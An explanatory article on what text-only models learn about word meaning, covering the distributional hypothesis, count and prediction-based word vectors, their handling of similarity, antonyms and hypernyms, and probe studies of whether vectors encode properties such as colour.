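# What models trained only on text can and cannot learn about meaning

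## How does a model learn what a word means from text alone?

Distributional semantics studies word meaning through the contexts in which words occur. A distributional model takes a large body of text and produces a list of numbers for each word, called a word vector, so that words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. The model uses no other information, such as dictionaries, pictures or lists of facts.

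A program produced one widely used set of word vectors from about 100 billion words of Google News text, according to *Are distributional representations ready for the real world?* (Lucy and Gauthier, 2017). Its input included no pictures of bananas, but it can still place *banana* close to *mango* and far from *tractor*. It is less clear whether it can also recover the fact that bananas are yellow. *Distributional semantics in linguistic and cognitive research* (Lenci, 2008) noted that the models of the time had trouble with that property.

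### The company words keep

All distributional models are based on the distributional hypothesis, the claim that words occurring in similar contexts have similar meanings. Textbooks usually credit it to two linguists of the 1950s, the American Zellig Harris and the Englishman J. R. Firth.

Harris (1954), in *Distributional Structure*, wanted to describe a language entirely by which of its parts occur with which others, without referring to meaning. He defined the distribution of an element as the sum of all its environments, where an environment is the other elements around it in an actual utterance. He then argued that distributions could be used to measure meaning. His test for synonyms was whether two words occur in almost the same environments, as *oculist* and *eye-doctor* do. The exceptions are mostly sentences that contain both words, such as one explaining that the first is a fancier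 name for the second. *Oculist* and *lawyer* share only some environments, since *lawyer* rarely appears in sentences about having one's eyes examined. In general, he wrote, "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution."

Harris's claim was more cautious than its later reputation suggests. He said that differences in words' environments often correlate with differences in their meanings, and that the amounts of difference roughly correspond. He also said that nobody could list all the words that occur with a given word, or fully define its meaning from them.

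The slogan now used to sum up learning from text comes from Firth (1957), in *Studies in Linguistic Analysis*: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps!" He was discussing the word *ass*, which in English occurs with *you silly* and *don't be such an*. *Cows* likewise occurs with *milk* in a way that *tigresses* does not. Firth held that this company makes up only part of a word's meaning. His analysis of any utterance began with what he called the context of situation, which included the speakers, what they were doing, and the relevant objects and events around them. Brunila and LaViolette (2022), in *What company do words keep?*, compared Firth with Harris and found two quite different theories that computer scientists habitually cite as one. Harris, unlike Firth, kept to relations within language.

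Lenci also distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. The weak version holds that a word's meaning governs which contexts it fits into, so anyone who inspects enough of those contexts can infer some of the meaning. This requires only a correlation between meaning and context. The strong version holds that repeatedly encountering a word in its contexts helps to cause a person's mental representation of it. The psychologists George Miller and Walter Charles argued for something like this in 1991, on the ground that knowing a word means knowing how to use it.

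If a program recovers the colour of bananas from text, that supports the weak version for colour, but it does not show whether any child learned the colour that way. Testing the strong version requires studying people. Lenci expected the strong version to fit some words better than others. He thought it unlikely that anyone learns *dog* or *walk* without sensorimotor experience (through the senses and bodily action), but found it plausible that people learn *society* and *idea* mostly by watching how others use the words.

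### From counts to vectors

The oldest way to build a distributional model is to count which words occur near each other. *Distributional Models of Word Meaning* (Lenci, 2018) describes the standard procedure: count how often each word occurs within a few words on either side of each of a set of context words, put the counts in a table, reweight them, and compare the rows. No theory determines how wide the window around a word should be.

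Here is a miniature case with invented counts for three words and four context words.

| | feed | vet | drive | black | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 8 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| dog | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| car | 0 | 0 | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| total | 18 | 12 | 18 | 12 | 60 |

Raw counts are a poor guide to importance, because a few very common words swamp everything else. The usual remedy is positive pointwise mutual information (PPMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

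PPMI(word, context) = max(0, log₂ [ p(word, context) / (p(word) × p(context)) ])

*Cat* accounts for a third of all the pairs in the table and *vet* for a fifth, so by chance they would meet in a fifteenth of the 60 pairs, which is 4. They meet 6 times. The ratio is 1.5, and its base-2 logarithm is 0.58. *Dog* and *black* meet twice where chance predicts 4, which gives −1, and the formula replaces the negative value with zero. (A modest amount of text is weak evidence that two words avoid each other.) The whole table becomes:

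| | feed | vet | drive | black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.32 |
| dog | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| car | 0 | 0 | 1.32 | 0.32 |

Each row is now a word vector. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar they are. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Because no entries are negative, the cosine runs from 0 for vectors with no nonzero columns in common to 1 for vectors that point the same way. For *cat* and *dog*, the products add up to about 0.65 and the lengths are 0.79 and 0.94, so the cosine is 0.88. *Cat* and *car* overlap only in the *black* column, where the product is 0.104. Their lengths are 0.79 and 1.36, so the cosine is 0.10, and *cat* is closer to *dog* than to *car*.

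The reweighting matters more than it appears to in this small table. If a fifth column were added for the word *the*, with a count of 1,000 in every row, the cosine between any two rows of raw counts would rise above 0.999, making cats, dogs and cars practically indistinguishable. The PPMI values in that column would all be zero, because *the* occurs equally often with all three words, so the PPMI cosines would stay at 0.88 and 0.10.

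The count for *cat* in the *black* column reflects how often people write about black cats and does not measure how many cats are black. The cosine between *cat* and *dog* comes out right even though no column describes what either animal looks like.

Real tables have many thousands of columns and contain mostly zeros, so researchers usually compress them to a few hundred numbers per word. The compressed vectors work better, but people can no longer say what a given number in them stands for.

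Word2vec, described by Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, learns by prediction instead of using the table. In its skip-gram form, the program gives every word a vector of random numbers, plus a second vector for when the word serves as context. It then moves through the text one word at a time, adjusting the vectors to make the actual neighbours more probable. The probability of a context word c near a word w is exp(c · w) divided by the sum of the same quantity for every word in the vocabulary, where c · w is the sum of the products of the two vectors' entries. Computing that sum over hundreds of thousands of words at every step would take far too long. Mikolov and his co-workers therefore replaced it with negative sampling, an easier task in which the program has to distinguish a real pair, such as *cat*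 and *vet*, from a handful of random pairs. Each adjustment raises c · w for the real pair and lowers it for the random ones. Since *cat* and *dog* share many neighbours, training pulls both towards the same context vectors, and they end up close together.

GloVe (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) fits word vectors directly to co-occurrence counts. It is based on the observation that ratios of co-occurrence probabilities are more informative than the probabilities themselves. In a corpus of 6 billion words, *solid* was 8.9 times as probable near *ice* as near *steam*, while for *gas* the ratio was 0.085. The ratio was close to 1 for *water*, which is related to both, and for *fashion*, which is related to neither. GloVe adjusts the vectors so that the dot product of two words' vectors, plus a constant for each word, is as close as possible to the logarithm of their co-occurrence count.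 The difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so the difference between the *ice* and *steam* vectors ends up pointing towards *solid* and away from *gas*. Pairs that occur together fewer than 100 times get a weight of (count/100)^¾ instead of 1, and pairs that never occur together, which make up 75 to 95 per cent of the table, are left out. Pennington and colleagues give only an empirical reason for the exponent, which is that it worked modestly better than a linear weighting.

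Predicting nearby words and counting them are much more similar ways of learning than they appear. Pennington and colleagues showed that if one groups the terms of the skip-gram objective by word pair, the objective depends on the text only through the co-occurrence counts. Word2vec therefore trains on the same information as a table of those counts, though it never builds the table. In the experiments Lenci surveys, the two families perform about equally well once researchers tune the counting models carefully. So if the words that appear near *banana* give no information about its shape, switching from one of these algorithms to the other will not recover it.

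Word2vec and GloVe give *mouse* one vector for both the animal and the computer accessory, but a large language model can represent the two differently. It is a neural network trained to predict text, usually the next word from all the words before it. Its first layer is a table of vectors, one for each word or fragment of a word, much like the output of word2vec. Each later layer updates every word's vector with information from the other words in the passage, so *mouse* gets one representation in "the mouse ran" and another in "the mouse needs a battery". A language model can also tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", which give a simple counting model the same evidence. It can therefore use what a sentence states, while word2vec uses only which words appear near each other. If the training data contain no images, sound or action, however, a language model still learns about words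 from other words.

### Reading properties off a vector

No number in the vector for *banana* is labeled "yellow". To find out whether the vector contains that information, researchers need a record of what people know about bananas and a way to search the vector for that knowledge.

Many studies use feature norms, which are lists of the properties that many people wrote down for a concept. McRae and colleagues published the best-known set in 2005. They collected properties from 725 participants for 541 concrete nouns and kept a property only if at least five people independently gave it for the same noun. This rule removes eccentric answers, but also true properties that hardly anyone thought worth writing down. The result was 2,526 properties, about 13 for each noun. Some are taxonomic, meaning that they name the category a thing belongs to, such as "is a fruit". The norms sort the others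 under finer headings, including colour, sound, taste, function (what a thing is for) and encyclopedic (mostly general facts). Used broadly, the term *attributive* covers every property that is not taxonomic. Rubinstein and colleagues reported in 2015 that word vectors do far better on taxonomic properties than on attributive ones.

Lucy and Gauthier searched the vectors with probes, simple classifiers that each learn to predict one property from a noun's vector. For "is yellow", nouns for yellow things are labeled 1 and all other nouns 0. The probe multiplies each number in a noun's vector by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability that the noun has the property. Training adjusts the weights to bring these probabilities close to the labels. The average property in the norms belongs to fewer than three nouns, which is too few to learn from, so Lucy and Gauthier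 kept only the 267 of 2,526 properties that had at least five.

Even these probes are easy to overfit. After dropping ambiguous words, Lucy and Gauthier had 515 nouns, and a typical vector has 300 numbers. With that many weights to adjust, a probe can reproduce almost any yes-or-no labelling of 515 words, including one decided by coin tosses. Success on the training nouns therefore proves nothing, and a fair test has to use nouns outside the training set. A common scheme, leave-one-out, trains the probe on all the nouns but one, tests it on the remaining one, and repeats this for every noun. Lucy and Gauthier used it to choose how heavily to penalise large weights, which is the standard guard against fitting noise.

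The score that most of these studies report is the F-score. Suppose a test set has 100 nouns, 10 of which name yellow things, and the probe answers "yellow" for 8 nouns and is right about 6. Its precision, the share of its positive answers that are correct, is 6/8, or 0.75. Its recall, the share of yellow things that it found, is 6/10, or 0.60. The F-score is the harmonic mean of the two:

F = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67

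Plain accuracy would be 94 per cent, only slightly above the 90 per cent that a probe would score by always outputting "no". That probe's F-score would be 0.

F-scores for different properties, such as "is an animal" and "is yellow", can't be compared directly because they depend partly on how many nouns have each property. A probe that always answers "yes" gets an F-score of 0.18 if a tenth of the nouns have the property, but 0.67 if half of them do. A score of 0.67 can therefore mean real success with a rare property or no success with a common one.

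### What a text-only model might lack

People who say that a model trained on text does not know what *banana* means may be referring to different shortcomings, and evidence about one often doesn't show whether the model has the others.

The model might lack relations between words, such as that a banana is a kind of fruit, that *plantain* is close in meaning to *banana*, or that *ripe* and *unripe* are opposites. Distributional models deal with such relations, and cosines are the first tool for testing them, though a cosine measures only how close two words are, not how they are related.

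A model trained only on text might lack knowledge of the properties of things, for instance that bananas are yellow, curved and soft inside. These properties can be put into words, so a text could in principle contain them. Researchers use probes and feature norms to test whether texts do contain them and whether models learn them.

Someone can know that bananas are yellow without the experience of seeing yellow. Harris himself remarked that a person can have an idea or a feeling that the available language does not readily express. Scores on feature norms are not direct evidence about experience, because the norms also consist of words. A perfect score would mean that the vectors match what people write about bananas when a psychologist asks them.

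Reference, finally, is the relation between a word and the things it picks out, such as *banana* and the fruit in a particular bowl. A long tradition in philosophy, including Gottlob Frege and David Lewis, holds that an account that leaves out reference is not yet an account of meaning. On that view, a program could get the relations between words right and list a banana's properties without a mistake, and still not connect the word to the fruit.

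## Which relations between words do distributional models capture, and which do they confuse?

In a distributional model, the nearest neighbours of *dog* typically include *cat*, *animal*, *puppy*, *tail* and *owner*. Each is related to *dog* in a different way. A cat is another kind of pet, *animal* names the category, a puppy is a young dog, a tail is part of a dog, and an owner is a person who keeps a dog. Cosine similarity does not distinguish between these relations, though this hardly matters for some tasks.

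### Where word vectors do well

The best-known synonym test consists of 80 old multiple-choice questions from the Test of English as a Foreign Language. One question gives the word *levied* and offers *imposed*, *believed*, *requested* and *correlated*. The program answers with whichever option has the largest cosine with *levied*. In 1997 latent semantic analysis, a counting model that compresses its table to about 300 numbers per word, got 64 per cent of the questions right. That was almost exactly the average of a large group of applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries. Baroni, Dinu and Kruszewski (2014), in *Don't count, predict!*, got 91 per cent with word2vec, against 76 per cent for the best of their own counting models. (They also mention an earlier team that reached 100 per cent by searching very thoroughly through the settings of a counting model, so the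 gap owes something to tuning.)

The wrong options in the *levied* question are easy to reject because none is an opposite of *levied* or a word that often appears with it, such as *tax*. A model could answer correctly even if it placed *tax* closer to *levied* than it placed *imposed*.

Word vectors also work well for sorting nouns into categories. Baroni and colleagues ran a clustering program on the vectors to see whether it would group *helicopter* with *motorcycle* and *dog* with *elephant*. They scored the result by purity, the share of nouns that belong to the majority category of their group. Word2vec's best purities were 99 per cent for 83 nouns in 10 categories, 86 per cent for 44 nouns in 6, and 75 per cent for 402 nouns in 21. The researchers gave the program the correct number of groups in advance, which helps. Results on the 44-noun set were also erratic. The word2vec settings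 that ranked best over all the tests scored 77 per cent on it, while those that ranked worst scored 82.

Word vectors became famous for solving analogies, such as *brother* is to *sister* as *grandson* is to *granddaughter*. To find the last word, the program subtracts the vector for *brother* from the vector for *sister*, adds the vector for *grandson*, and picks the word nearest to the result. Word2vec got 68 per cent of about 19,500 such questions right, choosing from 300,000 words. Many researchers took this to mean that a relation such as male to female corresponds to a constant direction in the vector space.

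Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, traced part of the score to the convention that the program may not answer with any of the three words in the question. When Linzen lifted that ban, the word nearest to the result was the third question word in 93 per cent of cases. So the arithmetic usually ends close to the third word, *grandson* in the example, and the answer is often the nearest neighbour that the rules allow. For plurals, a program that ignored the first two words and returned the nearest neighbour of the third got 70 per cent right, and one that moved in the opposite direction still got 45 per cent. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, also criticised the method for depending on how similar the vectors already are. The full arithmetic did beat every shortcut that Linzen tried,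 so the directions carry some information about the relation, but much less than one might infer from the score of 68 per cent.

### Similarity and relatedness

Coffee resembles tea. It has almost nothing in common with a cup, but the two often appear together. Psychologists call the first relation similarity and the second association or relatedness.

For years the most popular benchmark, WordSim-353, did not separate similarity from relatedness. It has 353 word pairs with human ratings. Its instructions called the rating a "similarity score" but described the top of the scale as "very closely related". *Coffee* and *cup* have a higher score than *car* and *train*, so a model did better on the benchmark if it also rated *coffee* and *cup* as the closer pair.

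Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) built *SimLex-999* to test similarity separately from relatedness. They took 900 word pairs from a database of free associations, in which volunteers had written down the first related word that came to mind, and added 99 pairs with no association. They paid 500 people to rate how similar the words in each pair were. The instructions gave *cup* and *mug* as an example of synonyms, and *car* and *tyre* as an example of words that are related but not similar. To check whether the instructions made a difference, the researchers had another 100 people use them to rate the WordSim pairs, and the average rating fell from 5.91 to 4.07.

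The score on SimLex-999 is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the pairs in the same order as the human raters and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The models of 2014 scored between 0.098 and 0.414, with word2vec the best, while the average correlation between two human raters was 0.67. The neural models scored even lower on the 333 most strongly associated pairs, as one would expect if association was misleading them. If anything, 0.67 understates human performance, because the models were compared with the average of all the raters, which is steadier than any one person's ratings. On WordSim-353, comparing each person with that average raises the human figure from 0.61 to 0.76.

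Part of the confusion comes from the size of the context window. In the sentence "The waiter poured hot coffee into her cup," a window of two words on either side gives *coffee* the contexts *poured* and *hot*, but gives *cup* neither. With a window of five words, *cup* gets them too. Over millions of sentences, a wide window therefore gives similar vectors to words from the same scene, such as *coffee* and *cup*, while a narrow one favours words that can fill the same position, such as *coffee* and *tea*.

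There is evidence for this, but it is less consistent than textbooks imply. Linzen compared word2vec models that differed only in their windows. The two-word window was better at some questions of word form, such as getting from *decrease* to *decreases* (70 per cent against 44 for a ten-word window). The ten-word window was better at matching American cities with their states (68 per cent against 42). On SimLex-999, however, shrinking the window from ten words to two barely improved word2vec overall and made latent semantic analysis slightly worse. Narrow windows helped with verbs and adjectives but not clearly with nouns. Replacing the window with grammatical links did help. In "cute cats drink milk", a parser links *cats* to *cute* as its modifier and to *drink* as its verb, however many words stand between them. Word vectors that used these links as contexts beat ordinary word2vec vectors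 from the same text, and the gain was especially large on the strongly associated pairs.

These scores are all out of date, because they come from models that give each word one vector and compare each pair of words with one cosine. A current large language model doesn't have to fit similarity and relatedness into a single number. Given the instructions that Hill and colleagues gave their raters, it can apply the distinction or explain it.

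### Why opposites look alike

Distributional models have more trouble with antonyms. *Hot* and *cold* both fit in "a ___ drink", "the water is too ___" and "___ weather", because anything that has a temperature can be either. Since the two words share so many neighbours, training pulls their vectors together, as it does with *cat* and *dog*. The words differ in when the sentences containing them are true, and co-occurrence counts don't record that.

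A true near-synonym can even lose out to an opposite. Here are some invented counts:

| | water | weather | drink | oven | snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 8 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| cold | 8 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| chilly | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The cosine between *hot* and *cold* is 0.93, higher than the 0.77 between *cold* and *chilly*. Context words such as *oven* and *snow* separate *hot* from *cold*, but the contexts the two opposites share outweigh them. *Chilly* is less similar to *cold* because people use it for a narrower range of things. Opposites are often everyday words that are equally common and plain, whereas synonyms tend to differ in style or scope.

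People easily distinguish association from similarity. Of the 999 pairs in SimLex, *smart* and *dumb* rank 92nd for association but 947th for similarity, and *leave* and *enter* rank 89th and 841st. Raters for WordSim-353, however, were told to count antonyms as similar, so a model could confuse *smart* with *dumb* without lowering its score on that dataset.

Antonyms are not the only reason for the low SimLex scores, though. Every model that Hill and colleagues compared by part of speech did better on adjectives than on nouns or verbs, even though one would expect opposites to lower scores most for adjectives. Human raters also agreed most about adjectives, and Hill and colleagues suggest this is because many of the pairs lie on one obvious scale, such as *freezing*, *cold*, *warm*, *hot*. Perhaps this helped the models too.

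Large language models learn from evidence that word2vec ignores. In "The soup was too hot, so she waited for it to", the next word is far more likely to be *cool* than *boil*, and a model that treated *hot* and *cold* as interchangeable would predict badly. Sentences that state the opposition outright ("the opposite of hot is cold") are also evidence for a model that uses word order. Current models easily name the opposites of ordinary words.

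### Dogs and animals

*Animal* is a hypernym of *dog*, and *dog* is a hyponym of *animal*, because every dog is an animal but not every animal is a dog. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so a model needs an asymmetric measure to represent this relation.

Most such measures rest on the distributional inclusion hypothesis, the claim that a hypernym occurs in the main contexts of its hyponyms, and in others besides. Whatever people write about dogs, they can also write about animals. Suppose the counts are these:

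| | feed | vet | bark | zoo | wild | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| animal | 9 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 30 |

The simplest measure, Weeds precision, is the share of one word's total that falls in contexts where the other word also occurs. It is (10 + 6)/20, or 0.80, for *dog* in *animal* and (9 + 6)/30, or 0.50, for *animal* in *dog*. Because *dog* has the larger share, it is classed as the narrower word.

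Emerson (2020), in *What are the Goals of Distributional Semantics?*, repeats an objection by Laura Rimell to the hypothesis that a general word occurs in all the contexts of its more specific words: *mane* is a likely context of *lion* but not of *animal*. Speakers choose a word as specific as the occasion calls for, so someone who knows the animal is a lion will normally write that the lion shook its mane. The hypothesis would hold if people wrote down everything that was true, but they write what is useful to a reader, so some contexts occur only with the specific word.

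*Hypernyms under Siege* (Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg, 2016) compared many of these measures on four sets of word pairs. Some were variants of inclusion, while others relied on informativeness, the idea that general words occur in less specific contexts. For example, "cat" might occur with "drinks milk", while "animal" occurs with "drinks water", a context it shares with many other words. One of these informativeness measures, SLQS, takes each word's most characteristic contexts, calculates how evenly each context's occurrences are spread over the vocabulary (its entropy), and treats the word with the higher median entropy as the more general one.

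Each measure ranked all the pairs and was scored by average precision, which is 1 if every true hypernym pair ranks above every other pair. No measure was consistently best. SLQS did well at telling hypernyms from synonyms, where neither word is more general than the other. Inclusion measures did well at telling hypernyms from parts, such as *wheel* and *car*, provided that the contexts were based on grammatical relations. Antonyms were the hardest to tell from hypernyms. On the EVALution dataset, the best score was 0.88 for separating hypernyms from parts and 0.74 for separating them from antonyms.

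The measures did poorly when they had to separate hypernyms from all other word pairs at once. On BLESS, a set of 26,554 pairs, the best measure had an average precision of 0.54 over its top 100 pairs but only 0.05 over the whole list. A random ordering would have scored about the same over the whole list, because hypernyms make up 5 per cent of the set.

Researchers have also trained classifiers to detect hypernyms. They join the vectors of two words end to end, label some pairs as hypernyms, and fit a logistic regression. In tests by Shwartz and colleagues, this gave nearly perfect scores on most of the sets. But Omer Levy and colleagues had argued in 2015 that such classifiers learn which words tend to appear as hypernyms, such as *animal*, and then accept almost anything paired with them, without learning the relation itself. They called this lexical memorisation.

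Something like this has to happen because a logistic regression on two joined vectors adds up a score for the left word, a score for the right word and a constant. No term depends on both words together. Suppose it correctly accepts (*salmon*, *animal*) and (*rifle*, *weapon*). The swapped pairs (*salmon*, *weapon*) and (*rifle*, *animal*) contain the same four words in the same positions, so their scores add up to the same total as the correct pairs' scores. At least one of the swapped pairs must therefore also pass the threshold.

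Shwartz and colleagues tried this kind of swap. They added 139 false pairs, such as (*rifle*, *animal*), to the random pairs in a test on which the classifier had scored 0.995. It accepted 121 of them, and its score fell to 0.575. With the same change, the score of a simple untrained directional measure rose from 0.818 to 0.882. They disputed one part of Levy's account. When they made sure that no word appeared in both the training and the test pairs, the classifiers' scores fell only slightly, whereas Levy's group had reported a large drop. Shwartz and colleagues attributed the difference to the size of the training sets, because the earlier experiment had discarded about half of the pairs and trained on only half of the rest. The classifier probably learns which region of the space contains category names, so that training on *device* prepares it for *appliance*. It would then be doing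 more than memorising words, but without learning the relation between a dog and an animal.

Text contains direct evidence of hypernymy, the relation between a general term and a more specific one, in phrases like "animals such as dogs". Emerson notes that the best systems in the 2016 and 2018 shared tasks on hypernymy searched for these patterns and did not rely on word vectors alone. Large language models can also learn from such phrases, and a current one will answer no if asked whether a salmon is a weapon.

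### Negation, quantifiers and names

*Not*, *every* and *some* occur beside almost any word, so a model can learn little about them from their neighbours. The column for *the* was empty in the PPMI table for the same reason. The obvious ways of combining vectors don't help either. Emerson reports that adding or multiplying the vectors of the words in a phrase, entry by entry, works surprisingly well for short phrases. But adding the vector for *not* shifts every sentence's vector by the same amount in the same direction, so adding it twice shifts the vector twice as far, when a double negative should return it to where it started.

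Quantifiers such as "every" are even harder to represent. "Every dog barks" is true if the set of dogs lies inside the set of things that bark. One proposal that Emerson describes can represent this with vectors, but only by giving a separate dimension to every possible set of individuals. N individuals require 2ᴺ dimensions, so 300 individuals require about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

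Tests of this kind of reasoning have had problems. Researchers often test whether a system can tell if one sentence entails another, meaning that the second is true whenever the first is. In 2018, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues found that a classifier could score 67 per cent on SNLI, a widely used test set, without seeing the first sentence. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 34 per cent. The classifier did better because the people who wrote the sentences had left clues in their wording. A high score on such a set was therefore weak evidence of reasoning, both for word vectors and for the neural networks of the time.

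Names of individuals get vectors like any other word, and these vectors are useful for some purposes. In Linzen's tests, accuracy reached 90 per cent for matching well-known capitals with their countries, but was poor for matching countries with their currencies. Word vectors are worse at distinguishing individuals. Two people called John Smith share a vector, and two composers of the same period get similar ones because writers say similar things about them. As Emerson points out, most things in the world have no name in any text, and a model can't learn a vector for a thing that nobody mentions.

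Large language models have mostly overcome these failures. People routinely give them instructions whose meaning depends on *not*, *unless* and *every*, and the models usually follow them correctly. They can also distinguish two people named John Smith in the same passage, because each mention gets its own representation.

### Is entailment the vectors' job?

Westera and Boleda (2019), in *Don't Blame Distributional Semantics if it can't do Entailment*, reject the assumption so far that a good theory of word meaning should account for the step from *dog* to *animal*. They separate what an expression means in general from what a speaker means by it on one occasion. A speaker may use "the red cat" to pick out a ginger cat or a cat that someone has painted red. The general meaning must be whatever all the expression's uses have in common, and philosophers since Wittgenstein have doubted that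 anyone can capture this in a definition. A word vector summarizes many uses, so Westera and Boleda consider it a good candidate for expression meaning. They argue that reference, truth and entailment enter only when somebody uses the words.

Westera and Boleda also argue that the vector for *cat* models the word and not the animal, because it summarises occurrences of the word. Being a cat entails being an animal, but being the word *cat* rules out being the word *animal*. Strictly speaking, then, searching for hypernyms in word vectors means looking for a relation between things in a model of words. They allow that this shortcut may be harmless in practice, but they think that training vectors to respect entailment, as some researchers have done, makes the vectors worse models of what words mean.

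The tradition of Frege and Lewis, which explains meaning through truth and reference, takes the opposite view. Lewis wrote that "semantics with no treatment of truth conditions is not semantics". "Rex is a dog but not an animal" sounds contradictory to anyone who knows English, whoever says it and wherever, so the contradiction seems to belong to the sentence itself. Westera and Boleda answer that people who judge a sentence in isolation silently imagine a typical speaker in a typical situation. "Jack and Jill got married" seems to mean that they married each other, but a speaker can add "to their respective childhood friends" without contradiction. This answer works well for Jack and Jill but is less convincing for Rex, because it's hard to think of anything a literal speaker could add to remove the contradiction.

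Even if Westera and Boleda are right about where entailment belongs in a theory, that leaves open whether a model can learn from text that dogs are animals. Some part of the system still has to supply that fact, and they expect other parts of a neural network to do so, with word vectors as the first layer and later layers working out what a speaker means. Large language models have this structure, so their later layers may pass a hypernym test that the first layer fails. A poor result for word vectors therefore doesn't settle whether the text contained the information.

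## Which properties of things can word vectors predict?

The vector for *banana* lies close to the vectors for other fruits, so it carries some information about what kind of thing a banana is. In *How Well Do Distributional Models Capture Different Types of Semantic Knowledge?*, Rubinstein, Levi and colleagues (2015) tested whether such vectors also carry information about colour, size and shape. They found that a classifier can usually predict from a noun's vector whether the thing is a fruit, but is poor at predicting whether it is yellow.

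### Twenty properties and four sets of vectors

Rubinstein and colleagues took properties from the McRae feature norms and kept only those listed for at least 25 of the 541 nouns, which gave each classifier a reasonable number of examples. They also dropped attributive properties that amount to a category under another name, such as "has feathers", which picks out the birds. That left 7 taxonomic properties (bird, fruit, mammal, vegetable, weapon, animal and clothing) and 13 attributive ones (black, brown, green, white, yellow, "of different colors", large, small, long, round, loud, dangerous and fast).

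The researchers used four existing sets of word vectors. The word2vec set came from 100 billion words of text and the GloVe set from 840 billion. The Distributional Memory set has about 5,000 numbers per word, based on counts of grammatical links and phrase patterns in 3 billion words. The last set came from a version of word2vec trained on Wikipedia with grammatical links as contexts.

For each property and each set of vectors, Rubinstein and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine. This kind of probe looks for the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the "yes" nouns and the "no" nouns. They used five-fold cross-validation, which holds out a fifth of the nouns at a time instead of a single noun. These are some of the F-scores:

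| | word2vec | GloVe | Distributional Memory | dependency word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is a fruit | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| is a bird | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| is dangerous | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| is green | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| is yellow | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| is white | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| average of 7 taxonomic | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
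| average of 13 attributive | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

Across all four sets of vectors, every taxonomic property scored at least 0.60 and no attributive property scored above 0.50. The dependency vectors did best on attributive properties, but averaged only 0.37 on them, against 0.73 on taxonomic ones. More text did not clearly help. The GloVe vectors, trained on 840 billion words, had a lower attributive average than the dependency vectors, trained on Wikipedia. But the two sets also differ in method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of corpus size.

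A yes-or-no label doesn't capture the fact that people mention whiteness far more readily for a swan than for a house. Rubinstein and colleagues therefore also had the program predict how many participants had listed the property for each noun. With the dependency vectors, the correlation between predicted and actual numbers averaged 0.59 for taxonomic properties and 0.28 for attributive ones. With word2vec, it averaged 0.63 and 0.25. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, decision trees and ordinary least squares all did worse than the support vector machines, and the gap between the two kinds of property remained.

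### What a classifier scores by always answering yes

An always-yes classifier gets a higher F-score the more nouns have the property. Its recall is 1 and its precision is p, the share of nouns that have the property, so the F-score is:

F = 2 × p × 1 / (p + 1) = 2p / (1 + p)

*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that an uninformed classifier gets its highest expected F1 score by labeling every item positive, so this is a strong baseline.

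On average, each attributive property in the 2015 test applies to 61 of the 541 nouns, so p is about 0.113 and answering yes for every noun would score about 0.20. The taxonomic properties apply to 42 nouns on average, so p is about 0.078 and the always-yes score about 0.14. Rubinstein and colleagues did not report these baselines, which make the gap look worse for the attributive properties, since they scored far lower despite their higher baseline. The dependency vectors covered about 68 per cent of the distance between the baseline and a perfect score for taxonomic properties, but only about 21 per cent for attributive ones. The attributive properties also had more positive examples to learn from, so a shortage of examples can't explain the difference.

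Most colours scored little or no better than the floor, which is the score for always answering "yes". Across the four sets of vectors, scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.22 for white, 0.14 to 0.21 for yellow and 0.17 to 0.24 for black. Brown did slightly better (0.23 to 0.33), and green was clearly above the floor (0.40 to 0.45). The exact floor for each colour is uncertain because the paper gives only the average number of nouns per property. It would be 0.09 for a property with the minimum of 25 nouns. Word2vec's 0.19 for white would be no better than the floor if the norms list 57 or more white things.

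A score near the floor doesn't prove that the vectors contain no information about a colour. A support vector machine is trained to make few mistakes, and when few nouns have a property, it can avoid most mistakes by answering "no". So it can learn something about the property and still score below a classifier that always answers "yes". A classifier that answers "yes" at random, as often as the property occurs, has an expected F-score of about p, which is 0.11 for the average attribute. By that standard, the score of 0.19 for white might reflect a little information.

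The correlations from the second version of the test help here, because an uninformed prediction has an expected correlation of 0 however rare the property is. For white, they were 0.06 with word2vec, 0.10 with GloVe, 0.06 with Distributional Memory and 0.15 with the dependency vectors. With 541 nouns, chance will quite often produce a correlation of up to about 0.08. Word2vec and Distributional Memory therefore gave no detectable sign of whiteness, and GloVe and the dependency vectors gave a faint one.

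### Why categories are easier

Rubinstein and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because a category is a bundle of attributes. Animals usually have legs and mouths, make sounds and can be killed, and each of these facts leaves some trace in the words around an animal's name. White things have little in common except being white. Each trace may be weak, but a classifier can add up many of them to identify animals and has only one to identify white things.

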